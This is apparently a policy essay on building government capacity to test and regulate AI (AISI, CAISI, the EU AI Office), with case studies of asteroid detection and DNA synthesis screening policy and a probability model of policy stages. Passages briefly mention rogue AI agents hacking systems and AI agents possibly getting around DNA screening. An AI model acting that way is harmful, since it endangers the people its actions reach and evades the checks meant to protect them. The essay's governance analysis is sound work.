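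AISI has a better record of influence than CAISI. OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. The companies evidently take AISI's findings seriously. But a company can publish a flaw and release the model anyway, so the reports are weaker evidence that AISI changed anyone's decision.

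In June 2026 the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable. CAISI's staff seem to have tested the model a few days earlier, but Transformer concludes that their results had little effect and that the decision came out of a struggle for influence among the president's advisers and business leaders. CAISI also played only a minor role when the administration delayed and then approved GPT-5.6. Neither body, then, offers a clear public example of a test result that decided what happened to a model.

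Money explains only part of the difference between AISI and CAISI. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, so its testers can easily reach people who can act. CAISI's staff had fewer such connections, and in 2026 they lost much of their independence. In April the White House removed the new director, Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned about three months later. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments. It later asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two anonymous former officials. Some people hope this arrangement will bring more attention and money, while critics fear that officials will suppress findings the industry dislikes.

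### Pay, secondments and tours of duty

Specialists who can test advanced models can earn far more at the companies that build them. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told a House hearing in July 2026 that CAISI needs money to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", or temporary stints in government (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*).

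If a specialist costs $400,000 a year including overheads (an illustrative figure), CAISI's $10 million would pay for 25 specialists and leave nothing for computing. A bill from Representative Jay Obernolte would write CAISI into law and authorise $20 million, enough for 50 specialists. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the committee approved the bill in June. Obernolte thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million a year, but a House rule capped the amount his bill could authorise.

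Secondments are another way for agencies to get staff despite low pay. A university, company or other public body lends an agency an employee for a fixed period and keeps their job open. Secondees can start quickly, but one who expects to return to an AI company may hesitate to embarrass it. Academics mostly avoid that problem, though they may know less about how a company's internal systems work. Fellowships have the same strengths, but fellows also leave just as they become useful.

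When a government hires from industry, the experience that qualifies someone for the job can also give opponents a reason to remove them, as happened to Burns. He was a respected researcher from Anthropic, and Transformer attributes his dismissal partly to the administration's hostility to that company.

### Outside auditors and better tests

A government that can't hire enough testers can require companies to pay for independent ones. This works in finance, where auditors check accounts against detailed standards and can lose their licence. AI auditing has little of that structure yet. OpenAI and Anthropic have promoted independent evaluators, but the companies can limit an evaluator's access or end the arrangement. Companies also choose their own auditors under the White House accord, and the administration has not explained how it will monitor the companies' promises.

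Under Obernolte and Trahan's federal draft, CAISI would have licensed and overseen private auditors, though companies would not have had to follow the auditors' recommendations. The risk of losing their licence would still give auditors a reason not to be too lenient. Licensing would also require a competent public body to decide who qualifies, so private auditors reduce the need for government capacity but don't remove it.

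Auditors also need a standard to measure against. Sayash Kapoor, a critic of existential-risk probabilities, points out that there is still no standard way to test AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. Older tests of a flight-booking agent would check only whether it booked the right flight. An inspector has to look at every step to find out whether the agent made a serious mistake along the way. Work on methods for doing this is among the more useful things a researcher can do for this stage, because auditors, AISI and the AI Office could all use them.

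Supporting standards committees costs funders less than supporting agencies. Companies can afford to send engineers to months of meetings, while universities and charities usually can't. Paying for a few independent experts to attend would help keep a standard from just describing what the largest companies already do. There is little evidence on how much difference such experts make.

### Pressure to enforce

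Regulators may hesitate to use powers that would bring them into conflict with a large company or a foreign government. In November 2026 three groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, asked EU leaders in an open letter to back full enforcement of the AI Act. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. They want the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to build the capacity to check companies' statements about computing power and test results, because the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies report about themselves.

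The second request seems more valuable. A letter can encourage a regulator that is ready to act, but it can't supply evidence for a case. Groups that want enforcement could do more by using the AI Office's new complaint tool, or by helping employees use its whistleblower tool. The reports would give the office's staff facts that no company had selected.

### Whether to build capacity before a law

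The usual argument for building capacity first is that a crisis may produce a law faster than an agency can hire. An existing team can tell legislators which duties it could enforce, and it can start work as soon as the law takes effect. The AI Office's experience partly supports this. It sent its first requests within weeks because it had spent the previous year talking to developers. But the EU created the office alongside the AI Act, so the coming law was the reason for the hiring. A finance ministry is also more willing to pay for inspectors when there is a law for them to enforce.

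CAISI had widely respected specialists, but no statute set out its duties, so the administration could replace its leaders and silence it without asking Congress. Obernolte's bill would make that harder and would help with recruitment, since few people leave a secure job for an office that might disappear. The most useful way to build capacity early is to pass a short law that gives an expert body a stable budget, a defined job and the right to publish. Legislators can do this before they settle how to regulate AI.

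Some advocates worry that an expert body can become a substitute for regulation. A minister who has just announced £120 million for AISI can claim to be dealing with the risk, and the pressure for a law may fade. The British government has not yet kept its promise of binding regulation, which ControlAI's parliamentary supporters want it to honour. The industry also likes expert bodies. *Budget Bytes*, from the British technology trade association techUK, calls the extra money for AISI "a welcome win" and notes that techUK had asked for it. OpenAI has urged American policymakers to strengthen CAISI.

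Companies may give that support because they benefit when skilled testers find a dangerous flaw before a criminal does. They may also prefer a tester that can't fine them. Their position on a power to delay releases after a failed test would be better evidence of their motives. Nobody can show that Britain would have regulated sooner without AISI. Abolishing it would leave ministers with less information and no more power, so it makes more sense to keep it and ask for powers as well.

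### Dependence on the companies

A regulator that relies on a company for information, access and staff may find it hard to act against that company. The Commission first heard about the summer's hacking incidents from the two developers, before the news became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The companies deserve credit for that, but a regulator that learns of incidents this way doesn't know how many others it has missed. AISI and CAISI are in an even weaker position, because a developer that dislikes their findings can deny them access to its next model.

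Money can add to the dependence. The government will give Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offered up to £200 million in credits to use their models, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. The credits probably cost the companies much less than that, and the lab's job is to detect biological threats, so there is no direct conflict of interest. Still, ministers deciding whether to regulate OpenAI and Anthropic would know that a national laboratory relied on the companies' goodwill.

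Governments can reduce this dependence by paying for their own sources of information. The EU's planned test environments would let the Commission check a developer's results. Britain's 2026 Budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents with rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. If the unit's investigators can examine a victim's computers, they won't have to rely on the developer's account of what happened.

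### What officials say goes wrong

Officials' accounts show that these problems extend beyond AI. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people from late 2019 into 2020. They worked on AI or biotechnology policy in the British government, the US Congress, the UN, the European Commission, charities and companies. Most were sceptical that existing arrangements could handle a global catastrophe. A UN official responsible for health security said in early 2020 that "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late".

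Several interviewees thought that governments act only after a disaster. One, an epidemiologist who had advised governments, said in late 2019 that the world would probably take pandemics seriously only after a bad one, as the United States had done with terrorism after September 2001. The epidemiologist also said that public health agencies find it very hard to get steady funding, because governments budget for emergencies as unpredictable exceptions. CAISI has a similar problem. Its funding for 2026 was $10 million, the same as in each of the previous two years, while the models it tests became far more capable.

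Vague wording in budget requests is another obstacle. If a health ministry asks the treasury for money for "preparedness", the treasury will ask what that means and what the return will be, and the UN official said there was no standard definition. An adviser could fix this by listing the equipment, staff and running costs. A former government researcher blamed legislators' lack of time, comparing them to "single parents with three jobs".

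Interviewees also distrusted elaborate new systems. The UN official expected them to fail because of "turf battles", which is a reason to be cautious about proposals to move CAISI to the Department of Energy, State or War. Interviewees had more faith in small changes. One had helped a congressional aide alter a few words in a directive. The change sent a significant sum to ethics research, even though the aide's boss neither cared about nor understood the subject.

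Nathan and Hyams distinguish risks that governments neglect by accident from those they neglect because they would lose power or money by acting. Clearer budget requests and a few specialists can help with accidental neglect. These measures help much less when countries fear that strict rules will drive companies abroad, or when an American president treats a European fine as an attack on American industry.

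Many of the interviewees put their hopes in codes of conduct, research funders and investors rather than government. They hardly mentioned new public institutions to represent the long term, an omission that Nathan and Hyams think deserves further study. Officials may know from experience that such bodies achieve little, or they may prefer reforms that don't affect their own departments. The study can't show which explanation is right, because it had only 16 participants, recruited partly through trusted contacts. The AI Office, AISI and CAISI did not exist at the time, and interviews with their current and former staff could show whether the same complaints persist in bodies that governments built for the purpose.

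## Two policies followed from research to implementation: asteroid detection and DNA synthesis screening

Research in two fields older than AI governance has led to policies that have been implemented, or nearly so. NASA searches the sky for dangerous asteroids, and the US government has begun to require checks on synthetic DNA for some buyers. Both policies took decades, and neither is complete.

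### From a layer of clay to a survey plan

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter and two colleagues reported that a thin layer of clay from the time the dinosaurs died out contained far more iridium than ordinary rock. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust and more common in meteorites, so they proposed that an asteroid about 10 km wide had caused the extinction. NASA held a workshop the following year on the danger asteroids pose to people, but it did not lead to a search programme.

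Congress took up the subject a decade later. In March 1989 astronomers noticed an asteroid a few hundred metres wide only after it had passed the Earth at less than twice the Moon's distance. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, a professional society, urged the government to act. In 1990 the House of Representatives' science committee told NASA to hold two workshops, one on finding such objects and one on deflecting them.

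The detection workshop, led by the astronomer David Morrison, designed the policy in its *Spaceguard Survey* report of January 1992. The report set the size threshold for the search at 1 km, because an impact by anything much larger could ruin harvests around the world. Its target was to find more than 90 per cent of these objects within 25 years. It also called for six telescopes with 2.5-metre mirrors, which would cost roughly $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run, but Congress didn't fund them. The deflection workshop probably did the cause some harm, because it attracted nuclear-weapons designers whom critics suspected of looking for new work after the Cold War.

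In July 1994 the fragments of comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 hit Jupiter and left dark marks as wide as the Earth. That same week the House committee called on NASA to catalogue, within ten years, the near-Earth objects over 1 km (asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to Earth's). At a House hearing in May 1998, NASA committed to aiming to find 90 per cent of them within a decade, although no statute required it to.

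Joris, a student in Rotterdam, asked the Effective Altruism Forum for examples of policy on extreme risks. Factors that may have driven NASA's asteroid detection programme, according to Joris, include the comet, growing agreement that an impact killed the dinosaurs, the films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, and the efforts of people linked to Congress. Joris hypothesises that events that trigger action matter most, particularly small-scale versions of the risk.

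Judging by the dates, the comet is more likely than the other events to have prompted the policy. *Armageddon* came out in July 1998, after NASA had made its commitment. Geologists identified the dinosaur-era crater at Chicxulub in Mexico in 1991, after the House had already asked for the workshops. Even after the comet, NASA took four years to commit, and the committee could respond within days only because the 1992 report had already given it an asteroid size and a target for the search.

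### A goal NASA met and a mandate it missed

A survey doesn't move any asteroids. It lowers the estimated risk because nearly every object it finds turns out to be on a safe path for the next century. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* puts the chance of an impact by an asteroid between 1 and 10 km wide at about one in 6,000 in an average century. Once astronomers have found 95 per cent of these objects and know that none of them will hit, the remaining risk comes from the other 5 per cent:

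1/6,000 × 0.05 = 1/120,000

NASA met its 1998 goal two or three years late. In 2011 Amy Mainzer and colleagues used the infrared space telescope WISE to estimate that there were about 981 near-Earth asteroids over 1 km across. Astronomers knew of 911 of them, or 93 per cent.

Meeting the goal cost less than expected in the 1992 plan. NASA never built the six telescopes. The most productive early survey, LINEAR, used telescopes that the US Air Force had developed for tracking satellites, with new digital detectors and software that picked out moving dots. The programme cost about $4 million a year for most of that decade. There were also only about half as many large objects to find as astronomers had thought in the early 1990s.

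In December 2005 Congress set a more ambitious goal when it passed the George E. Brown Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act, which required NASA to find 90 per cent of near-Earth objects at least 140 m wide within 15 years. An object that size could destroy a city or a small country but would be very unlikely to end civilisation. When the deadline passed at the end of 2020, astronomers had found about 40 per cent of these objects.

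| Size | Estimated number | Share found by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1 km | Just under 1,000 | About 95% |
| At least 140 m | About 25,000 | About 45% |

Part of the explanation is that smaller asteroids are fainter. The light an asteroid reflects is proportional to its area, so at the same distance a 140 m object is (1,000 ÷ 140)², or about 51, times fainter than a 1 km object with a similar surface. There are also about 25 times as many 140 m objects to find, and many of them spend most of their time near the Sun in the sky, where telescopes on the ground can hardly observe.

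The remaining obstacle was money, because the 2005 act came without new funds. NASA told Congress in 2007 that meeting the deadline would take a new observatory, on the ground or in space, and that it couldn't afford to start one. The statutory deadline therefore achieved less than the promise made at a hearing, which NASA could meet with existing telescopes.

Outside reviewers later helped fix problems at the implementation stage. In 2014 NASA's inspector general reported that one programme executive was overseeing a loose collection of projects, and that astronomers had found only about a tenth of the objects over 140 m. NASA set up its Planetary Defense Coordination Office in January 2016. The budget for this work had already grown from $4 million in 2009 to $40 million in 2014. The meteor that injured about 1,500 people around the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in February 2013 can explain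 at most part of that increase, because much of it came earlier, when the White House wanted an asteroid for astronauts to visit.

The space telescope took even longer. Mainzer's team first proposed one in the mid-2000s, to a NASA programme that picks missions for their scientific value. The telescope was meant to catalogue asteroids, and it repeatedly lost to missions with more interesting science. In 2019 the National Academies recommended that planetary defence missions should not have to compete on scientific value, and NASA took the telescope out of the competition that year.

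The mission, now called NEO Surveyor, has a budget of about $1.2 billion. A budget cut delayed its launch from 2026, and NASA now plans to launch it in September 2027 and has committed to June 2028 at the latest. It will detect asteroids by their heat rather than by reflected sunlight, which makes dark ones easier to see. In its first five years it should find about two-thirds of the objects over 140 m. Existing surveys find only about 500 more a year, so without new telescopes they would need more than 20 years to reach 90 per cent. The Vera Rubin Observatory in Chile, which began work in 2025, will also help.

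### Companies that screened before anyone asked

A DNA supplier receives a sequence as text and sends back the molecule. Screening means checking that the sequence doesn't code for part of a dangerous pathogen or toxin, and that the customer is who they claim to be and has a legitimate use for the DNA.

In 2002, three scientists at Stony Brook, New York, made working poliovirus from chemically synthesised DNA, which made DNA synthesis a policy question. Virologists were not surprised, according to Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. David Baltimore and Vincent Racaniello had shown about 20 years earlier that DNA copied from the virus's genome could infect cells. But Baltimore and Racaniello had started with the virus, while the Stony Brook group needed only a published sequence and mail-order DNA.

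Some companies acted before there was a policy. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the supplier Blue Heron Biotech agreed to test a program called Blackwatch, which compared orders with the genomes of regulated pathogens. In 2004 the Harvard biologist George Church circulated a fairly complete design for a national system. He proposed screening every order, licensing the machines and chemicals, and creating a clearinghouse that would look for related orders at other companies. He also described how to test the system and who might pay for it.

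Two events made the industry more interested in regulation. In December 2004 Congress made it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without permission, and defined the virus so broadly that the law arguably covered the smallpox vaccine. Suppliers worried that filling an ordinary order could make them party to a serious crime. In June 2006 a reporter from *The Guardian* ordered a 78-letter piece of the smallpox genome, which has about 185,000 letters, to a house in London. That summer seven companies formed a consortium to harmonise their safeguards and to lobby for regulation they considered sensible.

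In December 2006 a federal advisory board on biosecurity recommended common, compulsory screening standards, and proposed that federally funded researchers be required to buy from suppliers that met them. An interagency group took up the report in 2007, so its influence on the government is well documented. But the group chose voluntary guidelines, which would be easier to update than a law and wouldn't need a regulator. The government didn't set up the kind of enforceable purchasing rule the board had recommended until 2026.

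DNA synthesis companies argued over how much screening was enough. In 2009 two large suppliers proposed checking orders automatically against a fixed list, with no human review. This would have been faster and cheaper, but critics thought it weaker than what many firms already did. The two suppliers dropped the proposal within months and joined three other companies in the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose protocol required an expert to review every suspicious match.

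Eight days after the consortium launched, the US health department published draft guidance, and it issued the final version in October 2010. The legal review *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* describes this as the first such guidance from any national government. Under it, a supplier of double-stranded DNA was asked to take these steps:

1. Verify the customer's identity and look for warning signs, such as an implausible use.
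2. Compare the order with public genetic databases, closely enough to catch a dangerous stretch of 200 letters inside a longer harmless one.
3. Check both strands of the DNA, and translate each into protein in three ways, because cells read DNA three letters at a time and the reading can start at any of three positions.
4. Find the known organism or toxin that each stretch most resembles. If it is on a government control list, investigate the customer and the intended use.
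5. Contact the FBI if doubts remain.

Some people in the industry complained that the guidance set a lower standard than companies had already accepted. A 2015 study from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research centre, found widespread compliance anyway. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that by 2024 the major suppliers commonly screened but smaller ones did so inconsistently.

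Gaps in coverage matter more for DNA screening than for asteroid detection. Finding 95 per cent of the large asteroids removes about 95 per cent of the estimated risk from them, because an asteroid's chance of hitting Earth doesn't depend on whether astronomers have found it. But if 95 per cent of DNA suppliers screen, a determined buyer can look for one of the other 5 per cent. Writing as a supplier in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack says that screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning away revenue, so a provider that skips it may win the sale.

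### From guidance to a condition of funding

In January 2018 Canadian researchers published a method for building horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. Experts had thought such viruses too large and awkward to make. The White House science office began reviewing the 2010 screening guidance the same year, but the effort lapsed. The health department restarted it in August 2020 with 25 questions for the public, published a draft in April 2022 and finished in October 2023.

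The revised guidance also covered RNA, single-stranded DNA, and harmful sequences from organisms not on any control list. It reduced the screened length from 200 letters to 50. Many commenters asked the government to supply a database of these "sequences of concern", though some feared that a public one would help people who wanted to cause harm. According to the guidance, a full database might not exist yet, so each company still had to decide largely for itself which sequences were of concern.

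All of this remained voluntary until later the same month, when President Biden's executive order on AI directed agencies to make screening by suppliers a condition of federal research money. Mehta and Hopkins attribute the progress since 2022 to a policy window, in which new worries about AI arose after solutions had matured for years. They count three federal actions between 2006 and 2018 and 18 since 2022. Their count includes letters, strategy documents and bills, so it is a better measure of attention than of policy.

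OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) implemented the order in April, and the government revised it that September after complaints from those affected. The April version covered any sequence found only in a regulated pathogen. The revision narrowed this to genes known to contribute to disease or toxicity. Suppliers would declare their own compliance.

The order behind the Biden framework asked the standards agency NIST for technical standards and ways to check compliance, and the Department of Homeland Security for stress tests. The framework depended on this work, but according to Epstein and colleagues, neither agency had produced its part when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

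The funding condition was due to take effect on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, Trump signed a new order on the safety of biological research, directing agencies to revise or replace the framework. *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, notes that he also asked for proposals within 180 days for legislation covering buyers without federal funding. ARI wanted the White House to approach Congress sooner.

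The August 2025 deadline for a new framework passed without one, and the old framework's timetable continued to cause problems. On 2 October 2026, Ram (2026) warned in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that in 11 days suppliers would have to start flagging sequences by their function, even if they resembled nothing on a government list. The guidance meant to explain how to do this had not appeared.

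### The policy of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a replacement, NSTM-6. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its requirements. Anyone who receives federal life-science funding, directly or through another organisation, must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and benchtop synthesisers (machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory), only from certified suppliers. The requirements take effect in phases and apply in full from October 2027.

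To be certified, a supplier must verify its customers and screen every order of 50 letters or more with software that NIST has approved. It must also report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. A new benchtop machine must not run any job that approved software hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. NIST will also test suppliers and their software with mock attacks, which replace the self-declarations of 2024. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

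The Chinese account *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that the biosecurity experts *Science* interviewed welcomed the policy with reservations. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worried that somebody could split a dangerous sequence into pieces too short to screen and order them from different suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy doesn't cover benchtop machines already in use, and that DNA synthesis is only one way to make a pathogen. In 2010 Gronvall had welcomed the voluntary guidance and advised against stricter oversight. By 2021 she was testifying for a Maryland bill that would have required certification, but its sponsors withdrew it.

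NIST's new duties are "subject to the availability of funding", and Stanford's Drew Endy doubted that the money would come. The 2005 asteroid act had the same weakness, because Congress set a task without paying for it. If NIST approves no software, certification can't work as designed.

Funders and campaigners worked on this policy, but their effect is hard to isolate. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for the funder Sentinel Bio, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) thank "champions inside and outside of government". One of the three, Tessa Alexanian, had built a free screening tool, promoted it around the world and advised on several policies before she joined Sentinel. Careers like hers span design, advocacy and implementation, so they can't be assigned to a single stage.

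In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for compulsory screening. DNA manufacturers also signed, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The manufacturers' signatures are stronger evidence of support because AI companies would bear little of the cost. The letter called for legislation, and Trump had ordered a new framework a year earlier, so there is little reason to credit the letter with November's policy.

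### What is mandatory in December 2026

| Place | Binding now | Voluntary or pending |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Federally funded life scientists must buy from certified suppliers, in phases until October 2027 | Screening for all other buyers; bills S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 would require it |
| California | The California State University system must have guidance on buying from suppliers with safeguards | AB 1864, introduced in February 2026, proposed screening duties within the state |
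| European Union | No EU-wide duty to screen | The proposed Biotech Act would require it, with penalties of up to 5% of worldwide annual revenue; adoption is expected in 2027 |
| United Kingdom | No duty to screen | Government guidance since October 2024 |
| New Zealand | No duty to screen | A gene technology bill, stalled over its rules on genetically modified organisms |
| China | No national screening policy | Some large suppliers, including BGI, follow the industry consortium's protocol |

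Other laws still apply. For example, American suppliers can be liable if they send regulated sequences to someone without authorisation, and export controls cover some orders. But a US supplier that sells only to private customers has no general duty to screen, and the new policy gives it no incentive to do so.

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741, the better documented of the two federal bills, in January 2026. It would direct the Commerce Department to make suppliers screen orders and customers, and would set up a place at NIST to test biosecurity tools, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then lapse and must be reintroduced.

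American rules can reach suppliers abroad, since US buyers make roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA purchases. Mehta and Hopkins argue that a rule for the whole American market could cover about half of global orders, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell there. The November policy covers only the federally funded part of that market, so its reach must be smaller.

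The technology is also changing. Sentinel's staff say that gene-length screening is no longer enough on its own, because new methods can assemble genomes from short pieces, and that AI agents may get around many current protocols. They think benchtop machines need to be secured and, as far as they can tell, nobody works on this full-time. Funding one full-time post would fill that gap more directly than another general report on DNA security.

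### The stages side by side

The stages overlap, so the dates in the table do too.

| Stage | Policy | Time | What moved it on | What stalled it | Interventions that acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Asteroids | 1980–1991, then alongside the surveys | Iridium layer, near miss of 1989 | Few telescopes, uncertain numbers | NASA workshop of 1981 |
| | DNA | 2002 onwards | Poliovirus and horsepox syntheses | No reliable way to tell from a sequence whether it is harmful | Academic studies, screening software projects |
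| Policy design | Asteroids | 1990–1992 for 1 km; 2005–2007 for 140 m | A request from the House | Cost of new telescopes | Workshops, expert reports |
| | DNA | 2004–2010, 2018–2024, 2025–2026 | Industry's fear of bad laws, advisory board report | Disputes over what to screen for, lapsed review | Options papers, public consultations, free screening tools |
| Advocacy | Asteroids | 1990–1998, and again for the space telescope | Comet impact on Jupiter | Suspicion of the weapons designers | Professional society, astronomers' testimony |
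| | DNA | 2006 onwards | Newspaper test, concern about AI | Low demand for binding rules before 2020 | Industry consortia, funded non-profits, open letter |
| Adoption | Asteroids | NASA's promise in 1998, statute in 2005 | Interest in the House science committee | Four years' delay after the comet | None known beyond advocacy |
| | DNA | 2010 guidance, 2023 order, 2026 policy | Executive action without a vote | Change of president, a missed deadline, no statute | Advice to the White House and Congress |
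| Implementation | Asteroids | 1998 to about 2011 for 1 km; 2005 to the 2030s for 140 m | Air Force telescopes, later a larger budget | No money with the 2005 act, competition with science missions | Outside audit, planetary defence office, National Academies report |
| | DNA | Voluntary from about 2001; funding condition in phases to October 2027 | Companies' own protocols | Standards that NIST and Homeland Security never finished | Free screening tools, planned NIST tests |

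These two cases can't show that a dramatic event, a finished proposal and a few allies in Congress are enough to get a policy implemented. Both were included because they succeeded, and the table leaves out proposals that had the same advantages and failed. Suppose 20 proposals each had a dramatic event and a draft ready, and only these two succeeded. The table would look the same, even though 18 of the 20 had failed. A commenter on Joris's post asked for such failed cases, and Joris agreed that they would be valuable but had no room for them in the thesis.

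The cases show that the stages need not come in order. Implementation came first in DNA synthesis screening. Companies had built software, argued over standards and investigated customers before the government published anything, and officials then wrote guidance that resembled what firms were doing. Later, the policy was adopted before its design was finished, because the 2023 order required checks that nobody yet knew how to verify. The new president sent the policy back to the design stage days after the funding condition was due to begin.

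The first asteroid goal followed the standard order of stages fairly closely. For the second, Congress set the asteroid size and the deadline before NASA had worked out how to meet them. The analysis that belonged in the policy design stage came in 2007, 15 months after the law. According to that analysis, NASA couldn't afford to comply.

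## Which stage limits the whole: the arithmetic, and the dispute over research and advocacy

After Congress ordered the second asteroid survey in 2005, NASA had no money for a telescope, so another study of impact craters would hardly have helped. Implementation was the limiting stage, the one where one more unit of effort would most raise the chance that good policy is in force. Some people in AI policy think advocacy is the limiting stage for their whole field and that too many of their colleagues do research instead.

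### Five chances multiplied

The simplest model treats the pipeline as a chain in which every stage has to succeed. Each stage has a conditional chance, which is the chance that it succeeds if the earlier stages did. The chance that a policy ends up in force is the product of the five. Take a proposal with invented chances of 0.8 for research, 0.5 for policy design, 0.2 for advocacy, 0.4 for adoption and 0.5 for implementation:

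0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.016

That is about 1 in 60, although no single stage looks hopeless. Raising the lowest chance, advocacy, from 0.2 to 0.3 increases the result by half, to 0.024. Raising research from 0.8 to 0.9 increases it by only an eighth, to 0.018. In general, adding d to a stage with chance p multiplies the result by 1 + d/p, so the same improvement raises the result more when p is small.

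The price of the improvement can reverse this ranking. The costs below are as invented as the chances.

| Stage | Chance now | Result if the chance rises by 0.1 | Cost of that rise | Gain per £1m, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 0.8 | 0.0180 | £0.4m | 0.50 |
| Policy design | 0.5 | 0.0192 | £0.4m | 0.80 |
| Advocacy | 0.2 | 0.0240 | £2m | 0.40 |
| Adoption | 0.4 | 0.0200 | £4m | 0.10 |
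| Implementation | 0.5 | 0.0192 | £1m | 0.32 |

Advocacy still gives the largest gain, but at these prices it ranks third in value for money. Weak stages may well be expensive to improve. A stage may be weak because rich opponents are working against it, and they can respond to extra lobbying with more of their own.

A funder therefore needs to know each stage's chance of success and what it would cost to raise it. A few success rates exist for adoption. For instance, American states enacted about 12 per cent of the AI bills introduced in 2025, and American cities adopted 27 per cent of the changes they had tested in trials. Nobody knows how much another £1 million would have changed either rate.

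### Seventy agreements in Oakland

Pressman and Wildavsky's *Implementation* (1984, first published in 1973) applied the same multiplication to a single stage. In 1966 the federal Economic Development Administration promised Oakland, California, about $23 million for public works that would create jobs for unemployed residents. Hardly anyone opposed the plan, yet several years later the agency had spent little of the money and created few jobs.

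Their explanation was that the programme needed 70 separate agreements. If the agreements are independent and all of them are necessary, a 99 per cent chance of getting each one gives:

0.99⁷⁰ ≈ 0.49

If each agreement has a 95 per cent chance of success, the overall chance is about 3 per cent, and 14 agreements are enough to bring it below half. *The EDA in Oakland*, a retrospective on the case, explains that Pressman and Wildavsky called the underlying difficulty "the complexity of joint action". Officials had to win all these agreements from many participants and then maintain them.

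Bowen's *The Pressman-Wildavsky Paradox* (1982) applies more probability theory and reaches a much more optimistic conclusion. People who carry out policies don't have to accept a single independent chance at each agreement, and the paper names four tactics that improve the odds. The calculations here are illustrative and start from the 3 per cent case.

- Persistence: officials who meet a refusal ask again. Two independent tries raise the chance of each agreement from 95 to 99.75 per cent, and the chance of getting all 70 to 84 per cent.
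- Packages: one negotiation settles seven agreements together, which leaves ten negotiations. At 95 per cent each, the overall chance is 60 per cent.
- Bandwagons: early agreements make later ones easier. If the first ten have a 95 per cent chance each and the other 60 have 99.5 per cent, the overall chance is 44 per cent.
- Policy reduction: officials drop the parts that need the most permissions. With 20 agreements left, the chance is 36 per cent.

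These tactics have limits. A second try adds little if the official had a firm reason to refuse the first. A package gives opponents more to object to, and if the chance for each falls to 85 per cent, the overall chance drops to 20 per cent. Policy reduction weakens the policy. Scott Wiener used both persistence and reduction in California when he followed the vetoed SB 1047 with SB 53, which had no compulsory audits. A bill with three times the chance of adoption but a quarter of the benefit has a lower expected benefit than the original, unless legislators strengthen it later.

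*Improbable Implementation* (Alexander, 1989) tested the original model and found that its conclusion depended on its assumptions and computations. The probabilities had no empirical basis, and the model fitted only one special case of implementation. The five probabilities at the start of this section have no empirical basis either. Such calculations can show which assumptions matter, but a funder who wants probabilities based on evidence has to look at what happened to real proposals.

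### Parallel routes, feedback and harmful policies

A proposal rejected in one place can succeed in another. Suppose California, New York, Congress and the EU can all use the same research and the same basic design, but each needs its own advocacy, adoption and implementation. With the chances above, the shared work succeeds with a chance of 0.4, and each jurisdiction then has a chance of 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.04. If the four are otherwise independent, the chance of a policy in at least one of them is:

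0.4 × (1 − 0.96⁴) ≈ 0.060

This is nearly four times the chance with a single route. The extra routes also change where effort does most good. Adding 0.1 to the shared design stage now raises the result by 20 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for adding 0.1 to advocacy in one jurisdiction. A good definition of a training run can help drafters in both Sacramento and Brussels, but a meeting with a Californian senator mostly helps in California.

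This argument for research and design also has limits. A design needs adapting to each country's law, and jurisdictions influence one another. New York's governor used California's law as a model when she narrowed the RAISE Act, so winning the first vote can make later ones easier to win. That favours concentrating advocates where the first success is most likely.

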